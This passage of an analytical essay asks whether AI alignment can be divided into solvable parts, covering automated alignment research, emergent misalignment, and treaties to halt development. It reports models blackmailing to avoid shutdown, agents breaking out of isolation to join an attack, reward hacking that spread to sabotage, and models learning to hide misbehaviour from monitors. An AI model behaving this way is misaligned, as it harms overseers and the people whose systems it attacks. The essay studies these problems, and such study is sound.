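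The agents found a much stronger conflict between safety and helpfulness. The easiest way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more requests, so the researchers added a rule to reject any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. Of the 73 rejected versions of the smaller model, 69 broke this rule. The table compares the best permitted version with the highest-scoring rejected one.

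| | Best permitted version | Highest-scoring rejected version |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closed on harmful help | 9% | 43% |
| Gap closed on self-harm | 13% | 58% |
| Gap closed on sycophancy or delusion | 17% | 65% |
| Gap closed on deception | 23% | 49% |
| Gap closed on child safety | 38% | 31% |
| Needless refusals, from 1 (none) to 10 | 1.05 | 1.87 |

This was a joint solution, which the toy model allows even when coupling is strong. It shows that the ten aims are compatible, at least to the modest extent that the agents achieved them, but it is no evidence that ten teams working separately would have succeeded.

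Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. They again had it address all the failures together, because repairing one can worsen another. For example, training a model to answer consistently can entrench bad tendencies it already has. Sonnet 5 brought the early version to an alignment score of 65 per cent in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. The comparison covers only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

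### Whether alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that simple interventions work very well on current models. In tests, earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. His team added some training examples, prompts and reward data aimed at such behaviour, and it fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

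These judgments depend on the quality of the tests behind them. Leike relies mainly on automated audits, which he calls very imperfect. Later in 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. In its assessment of these incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it could not find a single root cause. Coupled parts could cause such a failure, but so could several unrelated faults or a single fault that the investigators missed.

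Leike expects the hardest part to come when people can no longer understand what a system is doing. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes the same point, noting that people can still check current models' behaviour by reading it. Researchers need supervision to tell whether a fix to any other part of technical alignment has worked, so if supervision fails, they lose the tests for all the parts at once.

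Leike answers that people only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could still check this system's work because it would be in their own field. A reader replied that every part of research involves judgment, so no one can inspect the judgment separately. A model writing code makes dozens of small decisions about how to structure it, what to plot and which patterns to report. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, while human research groups make different mistakes and correct one another.

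*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that a shared mistake might go unnoticed. This is a good reason to limit claims to failures that people can already measure, as Chen and colleagues do.

### Training that spreads

The strongest evidence for coupling inside a model comes from an experiment in which training on one narrow behavior changed many others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, such as offering malicious advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this on the same questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

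They also trained a model on the same flawed code after changing the requests so that users asked for insecure examples for a class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so the broad misalignment in the other model apparently came from something it learned from the deception, rather than from writing bad code alone.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect in training closer to what companies use. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats earned rewards. As the model learned to cheat, it began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sometimes sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in chats, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent.

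When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Both sides of the argument can use this result. Nobody dividing alignment into parts would have grouped cheating on a programming test with sabotage, so a team working only on programming could have damaged the rest of the model without knowing it. Yet engineers could measure the link between cheating and the other misbehaviour and then weaken it, although they still had to deal with the cheating itself.

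Training can also interfere with monitoring. Großmann cites research in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor found misbehaviour in its written reasoning. This can teach the model to hide the misbehaviour, so the training looks successful while the monitor becomes less useful. Developers can avoid this by keeping the monitor out of training, but then they lose one way to correct the model.

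### When agents work together

Making a single AI system more aligned can worsen problems outside it. Großmann cites Jha and colleagues as showing that improving alignment in one sense can worsen it in another. For example, an assistant that gets better at carrying out its users' tasks becomes more aligned in one sense. But if many of those tasks are to write misleading political messages, the assistant also worsens a bad social trend, which makes it less aligned in another sense.

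Großmann argues more broadly that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. If developers use tests of a single model to justify releasing it, the results must still hold when it interacts with other models. If they need a second set of tests for groups, the first set did not establish what they wanted to know. The same problem arises again when groups of agents deal with people and institutions.

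Shen and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents were more effective but less aligned than single agents, in an experiment summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Großmann cites other experiments, which found that agents with a shared goal did worse once they could talk privately, and that changing the order in which agents interacted changed their collective decision. In another study, agents that each had a default opinion conformed to one another until the population held the opposite opinion.

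Another toy model shows how conformity can make tests of single agents misleading. Suppose 100 agents differ only in how many others must break a rule before they break it too. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. When developers test the agents separately, 99 of them obey the rule. When the agents are together, all 100 break it, because each one that breaks it leads the next to do the same. If the second agent had needed two others instead of one, only the first would have broken the rule, but the separate tests would still have shown 99 agents obeying it.

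The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was partly like this. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope, but gave its peers' participation as one reason to continue. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

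This is good evidence that developers need to test agents in groups. It is weaker evidence for Großmann's claim, because an agent that knowingly exceeds its instructions was not fully aligned to begin with. Better training of each agent or effective isolation might have stopped the attack. Developers can work on both, then test the agents together again.

### Finding the right division

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that people who divide a problem often skip the hardest step, finding a good division. It is fairly easy to list goals that together would amount to success, but in a good division each subproblem also involves only a few components of the system, ideally one.

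The division between inner and outer alignment has attracted a similar complaint. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises an argument by Alex Turner, who was then at the center, that developers may need neither a very precise objective nor a system that cares only about that objective. A parent can bring up a kind child with some well-timed praise, without having a formula for kindness or wanting the child to care only about praise.

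Wentworth mainly criticizes proposals in which an AI system splits a hard question into small ones, gives them to copies of itself and assembles the answers. This works only if nearly every difficult question can be split, because one that can't may spoil the whole result. He points out that even small companies whose staff share a goal have trouble coordinating. An engineer who agreed with him recalled that the best way to fix a laser fault was sometimes to change an algorithm, which only someone who understood both could see.

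Wentworth also cites experiments in factored cognition. In one, people worked on mathematical puzzles in relay, each spending ten minutes before passing the work to someone new. The groups struggled, but the organisers could not tell whether the cause was the puzzles, the teams or the software. One of Wentworth's critics had predicted the difficulty, because ten minutes is barely enough to understand a hard puzzle and explain it to the next person. He would have been more hopeful with thirty. Critics add that copies of an AI system have no rival interests, and that once one copy has worked out a good procedure, all the others can use it, whereas a company has to train each employee.

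Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, as production lines show, but he asks whether alignment contains one that does not. The relay experiment can't answer this. Neither can the comparison with companies, because nobody knows how closely teams of AI systems will resemble companies.

Dividing a problem can help even when the partial solutions can't be combined. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant wanted a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He first found methods that each had one of the properties he wanted, then methods with several, and finally one with all of them. The finished method has no separate parts that correspond to the earlier problems, but working on them taught him how to build it.

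Chen and colleagues' results fit both views. Their agents did well with ten failures that people had identified over years of research, but badly when the researchers reduced a failure to a single benchmark. Separating the problems was therefore a large part of the work, and people had done it, but without first understanding the whole of alignment.

### How far each problem can be separated

The parts of technical alignment affect one another, but so far this seems manageable. Engineers have found links between the parts by experiment, weakened at least one link by changing instructions, and improved ten behaviours together when working on them separately was risky. The premise is therefore probably false for measurable failures in systems whose work people can still check. For systems beyond human understanding, nobody has shown whether it is true.

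Technical alignment and target choice do not affect each other equally. In the first toy model, both teams react equally strongly to each other. If their couplings differ, each round multiplies the error by the product of the two couplings, so the process can settle even when one side reacts strongly, provided the other reacts little. Engineers need different methods for different targets. Nearly all the agents' methods for sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, while nearly all those for power seeking trained it on comparisons between better and worse responses. But the same search procedure found both kinds of method, so engineers need not start over when the target changes.

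People's choice of target depends much more on what engineers can offer. Chen and colleagues decided that a model should not refuse harmless requests more often than before. A charity that runs a helpline for teenagers might gladly accept more refusals if that closed 58 per cent of the gap on self-harm instead of 13 per cent, but a medical school might not. Neither could have made that choice sensibly before seeing the figures. People therefore can't finish choosing a target before the technical work begins, though they can choose one provisionally and revise it. This is harder with assistants that influence their users' values, because the technical work then changes the people who are choosing.

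Societal safety is the hardest problem to separate from the others. Developers can test a group of agents before release, but the tests can't include all the companies, governments and rival systems that the agents will meet. Technical progress also adds to the problem. Leike observes that because models are easy to steer towards good behaviour, it would also be fairly easy to make an equally capable malicious version of Claude. The people who run institutions can't prepare fully for systems that don't exist yet, but if they wait until engineers have finished, the systems will already be in use.

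## What this means for specifying a solution

Because the target, the engineering and the institutions have to develop together, it is very hard to specify a complete solution to AI safety in advance. But "specifying a solution" can mean writing down the final objective that AI systems should pursue, saying when the problem counts as solved, certifying that a particular system is safe, or setting up a procedure for people to keep revising their answers. If AI safety is a wicked problem, the final objective can't be written down, but much of the rest is still possible.

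### A final objective

A final objective would tell an AI system what to aim at in every situation and would never need correcting. If AI safety is a wicked problem, nobody can write such an objective. Even if it is not, the theorems about fixed scores are a good reason not to give a very capable system a final objective.

Some designers hope that the system will discover the objective by observing people. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, use the puzzle of the heap to explain when this can't work. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, at which grain does it stop being a heap? Some philosophers think there is an exact number that we don't know, while others think no such number exists until a community agrees on one. Similarly, a system may be uncertain about a standard that people already have, or people may not have settled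 on a standard at all. Observation helps in the first case, but in the second there is no standard to observe yet, so a system that reports one has in effect chosen it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, doubts that anyone needs a final objective. He uses "complete alignment" to mean that AI systems fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. The classic argument that safety requires complete alignment has three premises. A superintelligent system with long-term goals would pursue them so hard that neither outside restrictions nor internal rules such as "don't lie" would hold it back. It would also resist correction. Human values are so fragile that pursuing a slightly wrong version of them without limit would destroy almost everything of value.

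Carlsmith doesn't take any of these steps for granted, but he thinks that limiting a system's options and setting rules for its conduct can probably both contribute to safety, and that developers should not give up on being able to correct it or shut it down. If he is right, the lack of a final objective matters less than it seems to, because developers can aim for a system that is safe and useful without sharing all of anyone's values.

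### A finish line that leaves values open

Carlsmith proposes a definition of success that doesn't mention the right values. An AI system has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. In a "loss of control", this happens on such a scale that rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet. People have solved the alignment problem if they have

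- avoided a loss of control
- gained access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI
- built superintelligent AI agents
- become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely.

People could also succeed without solving the problem in this sense. They could *avoid* it by never building superintelligent agents, and perhaps get most of the benefits from narrower systems or enhanced human minds. Or they could *handle* it by building such agents and using them only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research, or under very tight restrictions. If they stay safe but give up the main benefits, Carlsmith calls the result a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

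The definition also does not require permanent safety, methods that would work on the most powerful systems anyone could build, or methods that let a developer keep up with a reckless competitor. One developer could solve the problem even while another's rogue system was about to take over. Carlsmith thinks people have worried too much about settling the whole future in advance. He wants them to reach a point where superintelligent systems can safely help with what comes next, including the design of later systems. If those systems couldn't find a safe way to go further, they could at least tell people so.

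Carlsmith's definition specifies when technical alignment is solved, but it leaves out most of target choice and societal safety. An AI general that obeys a dictator's order to invade a neighbouring country has not gone rogue by this definition, though it would if it refused to hand back the army. The benefits also count as available if a totalitarian regime controls them, or if people could use AI to cure cancer and choose not to. Carlsmith says that solving the problem in his sense is not enough for a good future.

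Rittel and Webber held that solutions to wicked problems are never true or false, but a claim to have met Carlsmith's conditions usually would be. Success would still be hard to recognise. Drawing out a system's abilities means getting its best work, and a developer who receives a mediocre answer may not know whether the system could have done better. A long record of good behaviour might come from a safe system or from one that has never had a chance to seize power. More research could reduce these problems of evidence without anyone first agreeing on values.

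*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea that alignment can ever be finished. It compares alignment to marriage, parenting and relations between states, which people maintain and renegotiate as everyone involved changes. A commenter replied that a system able to do this maintenance and negotiation competently would itself be a solution. A thermostat is a simple example, since a house never stops losing heat, yet nobody calls heating it an unsolved problem. But somebody has to set the thermostat, and people who share a house may repeatedly disagree about the temperature. The reply works for keeping a system on its target but doesn't settle who chooses the target.

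### Halting development until alignment is solved

The meaning of "solved" matters in practice if governments are to wait until AI safety is solved, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants them to. Großmann objected that without a stopping rule, they would wait forever.

One reply is that a halt needs only a threshold for ending it, which is less than a stopping rule for the whole problem. For example, a drug regulator can specify what a trial must show before a company may sell a new medicine, and can withdraw the medicine if patients later come to harm, even though nobody can say when the problem of human health will be solved. MIRI's demand for a delay "for as long as necessary" fits this reply.

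Members of the institute have drafted a treaty that shows what such a threshold might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10^22. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once

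- alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving alignment-related problems
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems are in place
- a cautious AI project exists under global monitoring.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that little attention has gone to how such an agreement would weaken or end. It distinguishes conditions for relaxing the limits from conditions for ending the agreement, so a halt could end in stages.

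Even a numerical limit needs revising. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years and 4 × 10^21 in five. By then a developer could train it without even being monitored. This is one reason they would also restrict research on algorithms, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

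The conditions for lifting the halt are harder to specify. The treaty would forbid strong systems, so researchers would have to build their record on weaker ones, and success with those might not carry over. Scher and colleagues add that leaders may want to wait until they have dealt with mass unemployment, concentrated power and instability between states. People disagree about what would count as dealing with these problems, so a treaty that made this a condition might have no agreed end. Leaders might also end the halt for an unrelated reason, such as fear that a rival was building superintelligence in secret.

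Großmann's objection to the word "solved" therefore holds, but it doesn't refute the case for a halt. A halt can have a workable threshold if it concerns the control of very capable systems. The more social problems its sponsors add, the harder it becomes to say when it should end. Großmann also warns that waiting for a solution may delay measures that people need now, such as making institutions more resilient. That is a danger if governments treat the halt as their whole policy, but they could take those measures during a halt.

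### A certificate for a particular system

Engineers may be able to prove something about a single AI system even if they cannot say when AI safety will be solved. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. As Großmann describes it, the approach combines a *world model* that predicts the results of the system's actions, a *safety specification* that states which results are acceptable, and a *verifier* that checks the system against both. This produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm.

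Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The parts might be as follows.

- *World model*: rain raises the water by at most 2 metres a day, and fully open gates lower it by 3 metres a day.
- *Specification*: the water must never rise above 20 metres.
- *Safety rule*: whenever the water is above 17 metres in the morning, the gates open fully, whatever the AI system wants.

The verifier has only two cases to check. If the water is at 17 metres or below, it can reach at most 19 metres by the next morning, even if the AI system keeps the gates shut. If the water is between 17 and 20 metres, the gates open and it falls by at least 1 metre. The water therefore never passes 20 metres. The proof doesn't require understanding the AI system, because the rule overrides the system above 17 metres.

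If the chance of more than 2 metres of rain on any given day is one in 100,000, the verifier can still prove that the risk of breaking the limit over ten years is at most about 3.6 per cent. But the proof depends on the other two parts. If the climate changes and heavy rain becomes more common, that figure is wrong. If the specification omits the village downstream, the system may flood it while keeping the water behind the dam within the limit.

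Some theorems seem to rule out guarantees of this kind. Großmann cites a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, who showed that for sufficiently general systems no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm. The usual proof of such a result supposes a perfect checker that can tell whether any program will ever do harm. For any harmless program, we could write a new one that runs it and then, if it finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when the old one finishes, so the checker could tell whether any harmless program finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

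A 2026 paper by Ayushi Agarwal, which Großmann cites, extends the known limits on verifying neural networks and general programs to alignment properties. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify a system that may receive unlimited kinds of input.

These results apply to a single method that must give the right answer for every system. The dam's engineers didn't need such a method, because they chose a design they could check and could reject any they couldn't. A checker that is allowed to return "don't know" can be reliable whenever it returns "safe", although it will reject some harmless systems. Engineers can also limit what a system may do, how long it may run or which inputs it may receive. None of this contradicts Großmann, who denies only that anyone can certify alignment in general for systems that people use in an open world.

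Where proof is unavailable, developers can use statistics. If a system passes three million tests without failing, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a million uses. But this holds only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in both. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, so their scores may have overstated their safety.

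A certificate is therefore possible where people agree on the specification and can predict what the system will do to its surroundings. A dam may meet both conditions, and perhaps so does an agent that writes code inside a sealed computer. An assistant that advises millions of people doesn't meet the second, because nobody has a reliable model of how its advice will change their lives.

### A procedure for revising the answer

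For systems of that kind, people can specify how they will make and change decisions. This approach is closest to what Rittel and Webber recommended. Dobbe and colleagues, who quote them, develop it in detail for AI.

Dobbe and colleagues take the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A choice is hard in her sense when neither option is better and they are not equal either. Suppose a city can either pay welfare claims faster or wrongly accuse fewer claimants of fraud. The two plans are good in different ways, so paying claims one hour faster wouldn't settle the choice, although it would if the plans were exactly equal. Chang was writing about one person's decision, but in a city the people affected also have different interests and unequal power, so the choice becomes political.

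Dobbe and colleagues find such choices at four stages of development. If the city were considering software to decide which claims to investigate, these choices might arise as follows.

1. *Deciding what the system is for.* The city has to choose who takes part. Including more people makes the decision more legitimate and makes it harder to agree on requirements that anyone can build. The city should settle whatever would stop the system from working, and leave other questions for the people affected to judge later.
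2. *Choosing what the model represents.* If the model ignores illness, a sick claimant's missed appointments may look suspicious. If it includes illness, the city has to collect medical records. When people can't agree and objections persist, the city should still be free not to build the system.
3. *Tuning and testing.* The software may meet its written requirements on old records and still fail in the welfare office, perhaps because busy staff accept every warning without opening the file.
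4. *Putting it to use.* People need to be able to leave the system or to object in a way that has some effect. A claimant who depends on the payments can't leave, so a working channel for objections matters more.

The stages form a cycle, and a problem at any stage can send the city back to an earlier one. Dobbe and colleagues care most about dissent, which they treat as possible evidence that the specification is wrong, much as protests against a law may show that it needs changing. Machine learning usually treats an unusual response as noise, as a reward model does when one annotator disagrees with the rest.

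The procedure preserves the option not to build the software, but it doesn't specify who can choose that option when half the city wants the software and half objects. It also has no deadline. Dobbe and colleagues recognise that a small number of companies control much of AI development, and they want democratic bodies with enough power to oversee them, but they don't design any. They go too far when they call deliberation the goal of AI safety rather than just a means to it. Claimants mainly want the city to stop wrongly accusing them, and the meetings are worth holding if they help with that.

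Published specifications for language models already work partly this way. OpenAI changed its Model Spec after surveying the public, and its developers began discussing the contradictions that outside researchers had found. But a model may encounter a gap long before anyone revises the document. Carlsmith imagines a specification whose wording implies that a model should lie about its own safety when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. The specification's writers never considered this situation, so it is hard to say what they intended, just as it is hard to say what the framers of the American constitution intended about technology they never imagined.

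Carlsmith thinks the most dangerous cases are usually clear. If a specification's wording somehow implied that a model should kill everyone, its writers would reject that at once, even if they hadn't thought of it beforehand. Some unclear cases may still have high stakes, and for these he thinks developers must either decide in advance or train the model to extend human concepts as people would on reflection. A revisable specification therefore needs a rule for what the model does until a revision is made. It would often be sensible for the model to ask a person or choose the action that is easiest to undo.

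A safety case can be revisable too, if its author states which facts it depends on and which changes would invalidate it. For example, the argument that a system is too weak to cause severe harm should lapse if the next version scores above a stated level on a hacking test, or if the company gives the system new tools. The case also has to cover the period before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so an argument about public use alone would not have applied to them.

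### Trial and error when a failure could be final

Any procedure for revision depends on people being able to use it again. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, in Hendrycks's textbook, advises that making AI systems safe will probably take trial and error, because it is often hard to know how well a remedy for a wicked problem works before trying it. New behaviour can also "switch on" as a system grows, so a small system's safety does not guarantee that a larger one will be safe. The textbook still recommends cautiously scaling up a working system over building a large one from nothing.

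But Rittel and Webber defined wicked problems partly by the lack of room for trial and error. If AI safety is wicked in their sense, Hendrycks seems to recommend trial and error where there is no room for it.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Rittel and Webber's point was that every attempt has consequences nobody can take back, not that planners learn nothing from a bad freeway. Attempts differ greatly in how much can be undone. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but it could not undo what the update had already led people to do. The important question is whether people can recover from an error well enough to try again.

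In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues start from this claim and explain why learning from mistakes might not prevent extinction. People can correct a weak system that misbehaves because it can't stop them, but the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. A method might therefore have to work the first time, under conditions in which nobody had been able to test it.

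They support this pessimism by citing easier problems that were still unsolved in 2025, when models obeyed disguised harmful requests, exploited their tests and lied to users. That evidence is now weaker, because simple training has since reduced some of these failures a good deal, at least in the situations that developers test. But Anthropic's audits missed the behaviour that later led its models to break into other organisations' systems, so good test results are not yet very reassuring.

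A simple mathematical model illustrates how much people can hope to learn from smaller failures. Suppose a line of AI systems has 20 hidden flaws. Some appear while the systems are weak, and developers fix those completely. Each of the others appears only in a system too powerful to correct and has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Flaws that appear only in the powerful system | Chance of catastrophe |
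|---|---|
| 20 | 88% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 0 | 0% |

Learning from weak systems greatly reduces the risk here: finding 18 of the 20 flaws early cuts it from 88 to 19 per cent. That is still far more than anyone would accept from a power station. Both sides can agree on this arithmetic while disagreeing about how many flaws appear early.

If AI abilities grow gradually, as Google DeepMind assumes in its plan, each generation of systems should reveal most of the faults of the next. Carlsmith adds that the same safety methods need not work at every level of ability, because people can use systems they have already made safe to help make stronger ones safe. Scher and colleagues doubt this because the first systems able to do alignment research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. There may also be no warning when a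 system becomes too capable to correct. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* points out that tests usually set only a lower limit on what a model can do, because nobody can test it exhaustively. And a system that misbehaved only when it expected to succeed would give no sign of this while it was weak.

Developers can survive more errors by releasing a system to a few users, limiting its access to money and computers, and keeping the means to shut it down. These precautions make trial and error safer as long as they work, but developers still have to decide what to do when the next system might be able to defeat those precautions.

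A halt is also a kind of trial, and people could end it if it proved to be a mistake. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI and could give authoritarian governments some new tools. Lifting the halt also would not bring back anyone who had died of a disease that AI would have cured. Still, humanity could resume development after an unnecessary halt, but it could not recover from extinction. How much this should count depends on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. For a risk of that size, waiting for better evidence is reasonable even if the delay does considerable harm, though people who put the risk near zero will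 see the halt mainly as a loss.

### The dangers of each label

The writers who say that alignment can't be finished still want people to work on it, though critics suspect that calling a problem wicked gives people an excuse to do nothing. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* calls for the best alignment techniques possible. Großmann wants developers and institutions to monitor the effects of AI continuously, respond together when harm appears, and keep the people who deploy AI agents identifiable and accountable, which is more work than a single certificate would require.

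The charge that the label permits vague standards is stronger. If every solution is only better or worse, a company whose system has done harm can say the problem was wicked and it did its best. One possible remedy, drawn from Großmann's own comparison with negligence law, is to judge an action by a standard that people could have applied beforehand. A hospital cannot eliminate illness, but it can publish its infection rate and say in advance what rate would make it close a ward. An AI developer can likewise say how many needless refusals or successful attacks it will tolerate, and what it will do if a system exceeds those limits. People may dispute the limits, and the limits may change, but outsiders can check whether the developer kept to them.

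Calling the problem "solvable" carries the opposite danger. A developer with a product to sell has a reason to announce that the problem is solved, and a narrow definition makes that easier to claim. By Carlsmith's definition, a company could truthfully say it had solved alignment while a competitor's system was about to escape control. He explains this carefully, but people who read only a headline would miss the explanation. One reader of the forum post worried that safety-minded companies already treat alignment as purely a machine learning problem, and put the chance that they are wrong at 70 per cent.

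Developers could avoid much of this by saying exactly what they have solved. An engineer can check the claim "This system kept the water below 20 metres in every case our model allows", and a villager can challenge it. "Our AI is aligned" is too vague to check or challenge. A useful claim names the system, the target, the conditions of use and the date of its next review.

Which of the two mistakes is worse depends on the system. For a chatbot that a company can withdraw, vague standards may do more harm than an early claim of success, because users suffer for years from faults that nobody has promised to fix. For a system that might escape correction, the early claim is worse, because people can tighten vague standards later but may not recover from wrongly declaring such a system safe.
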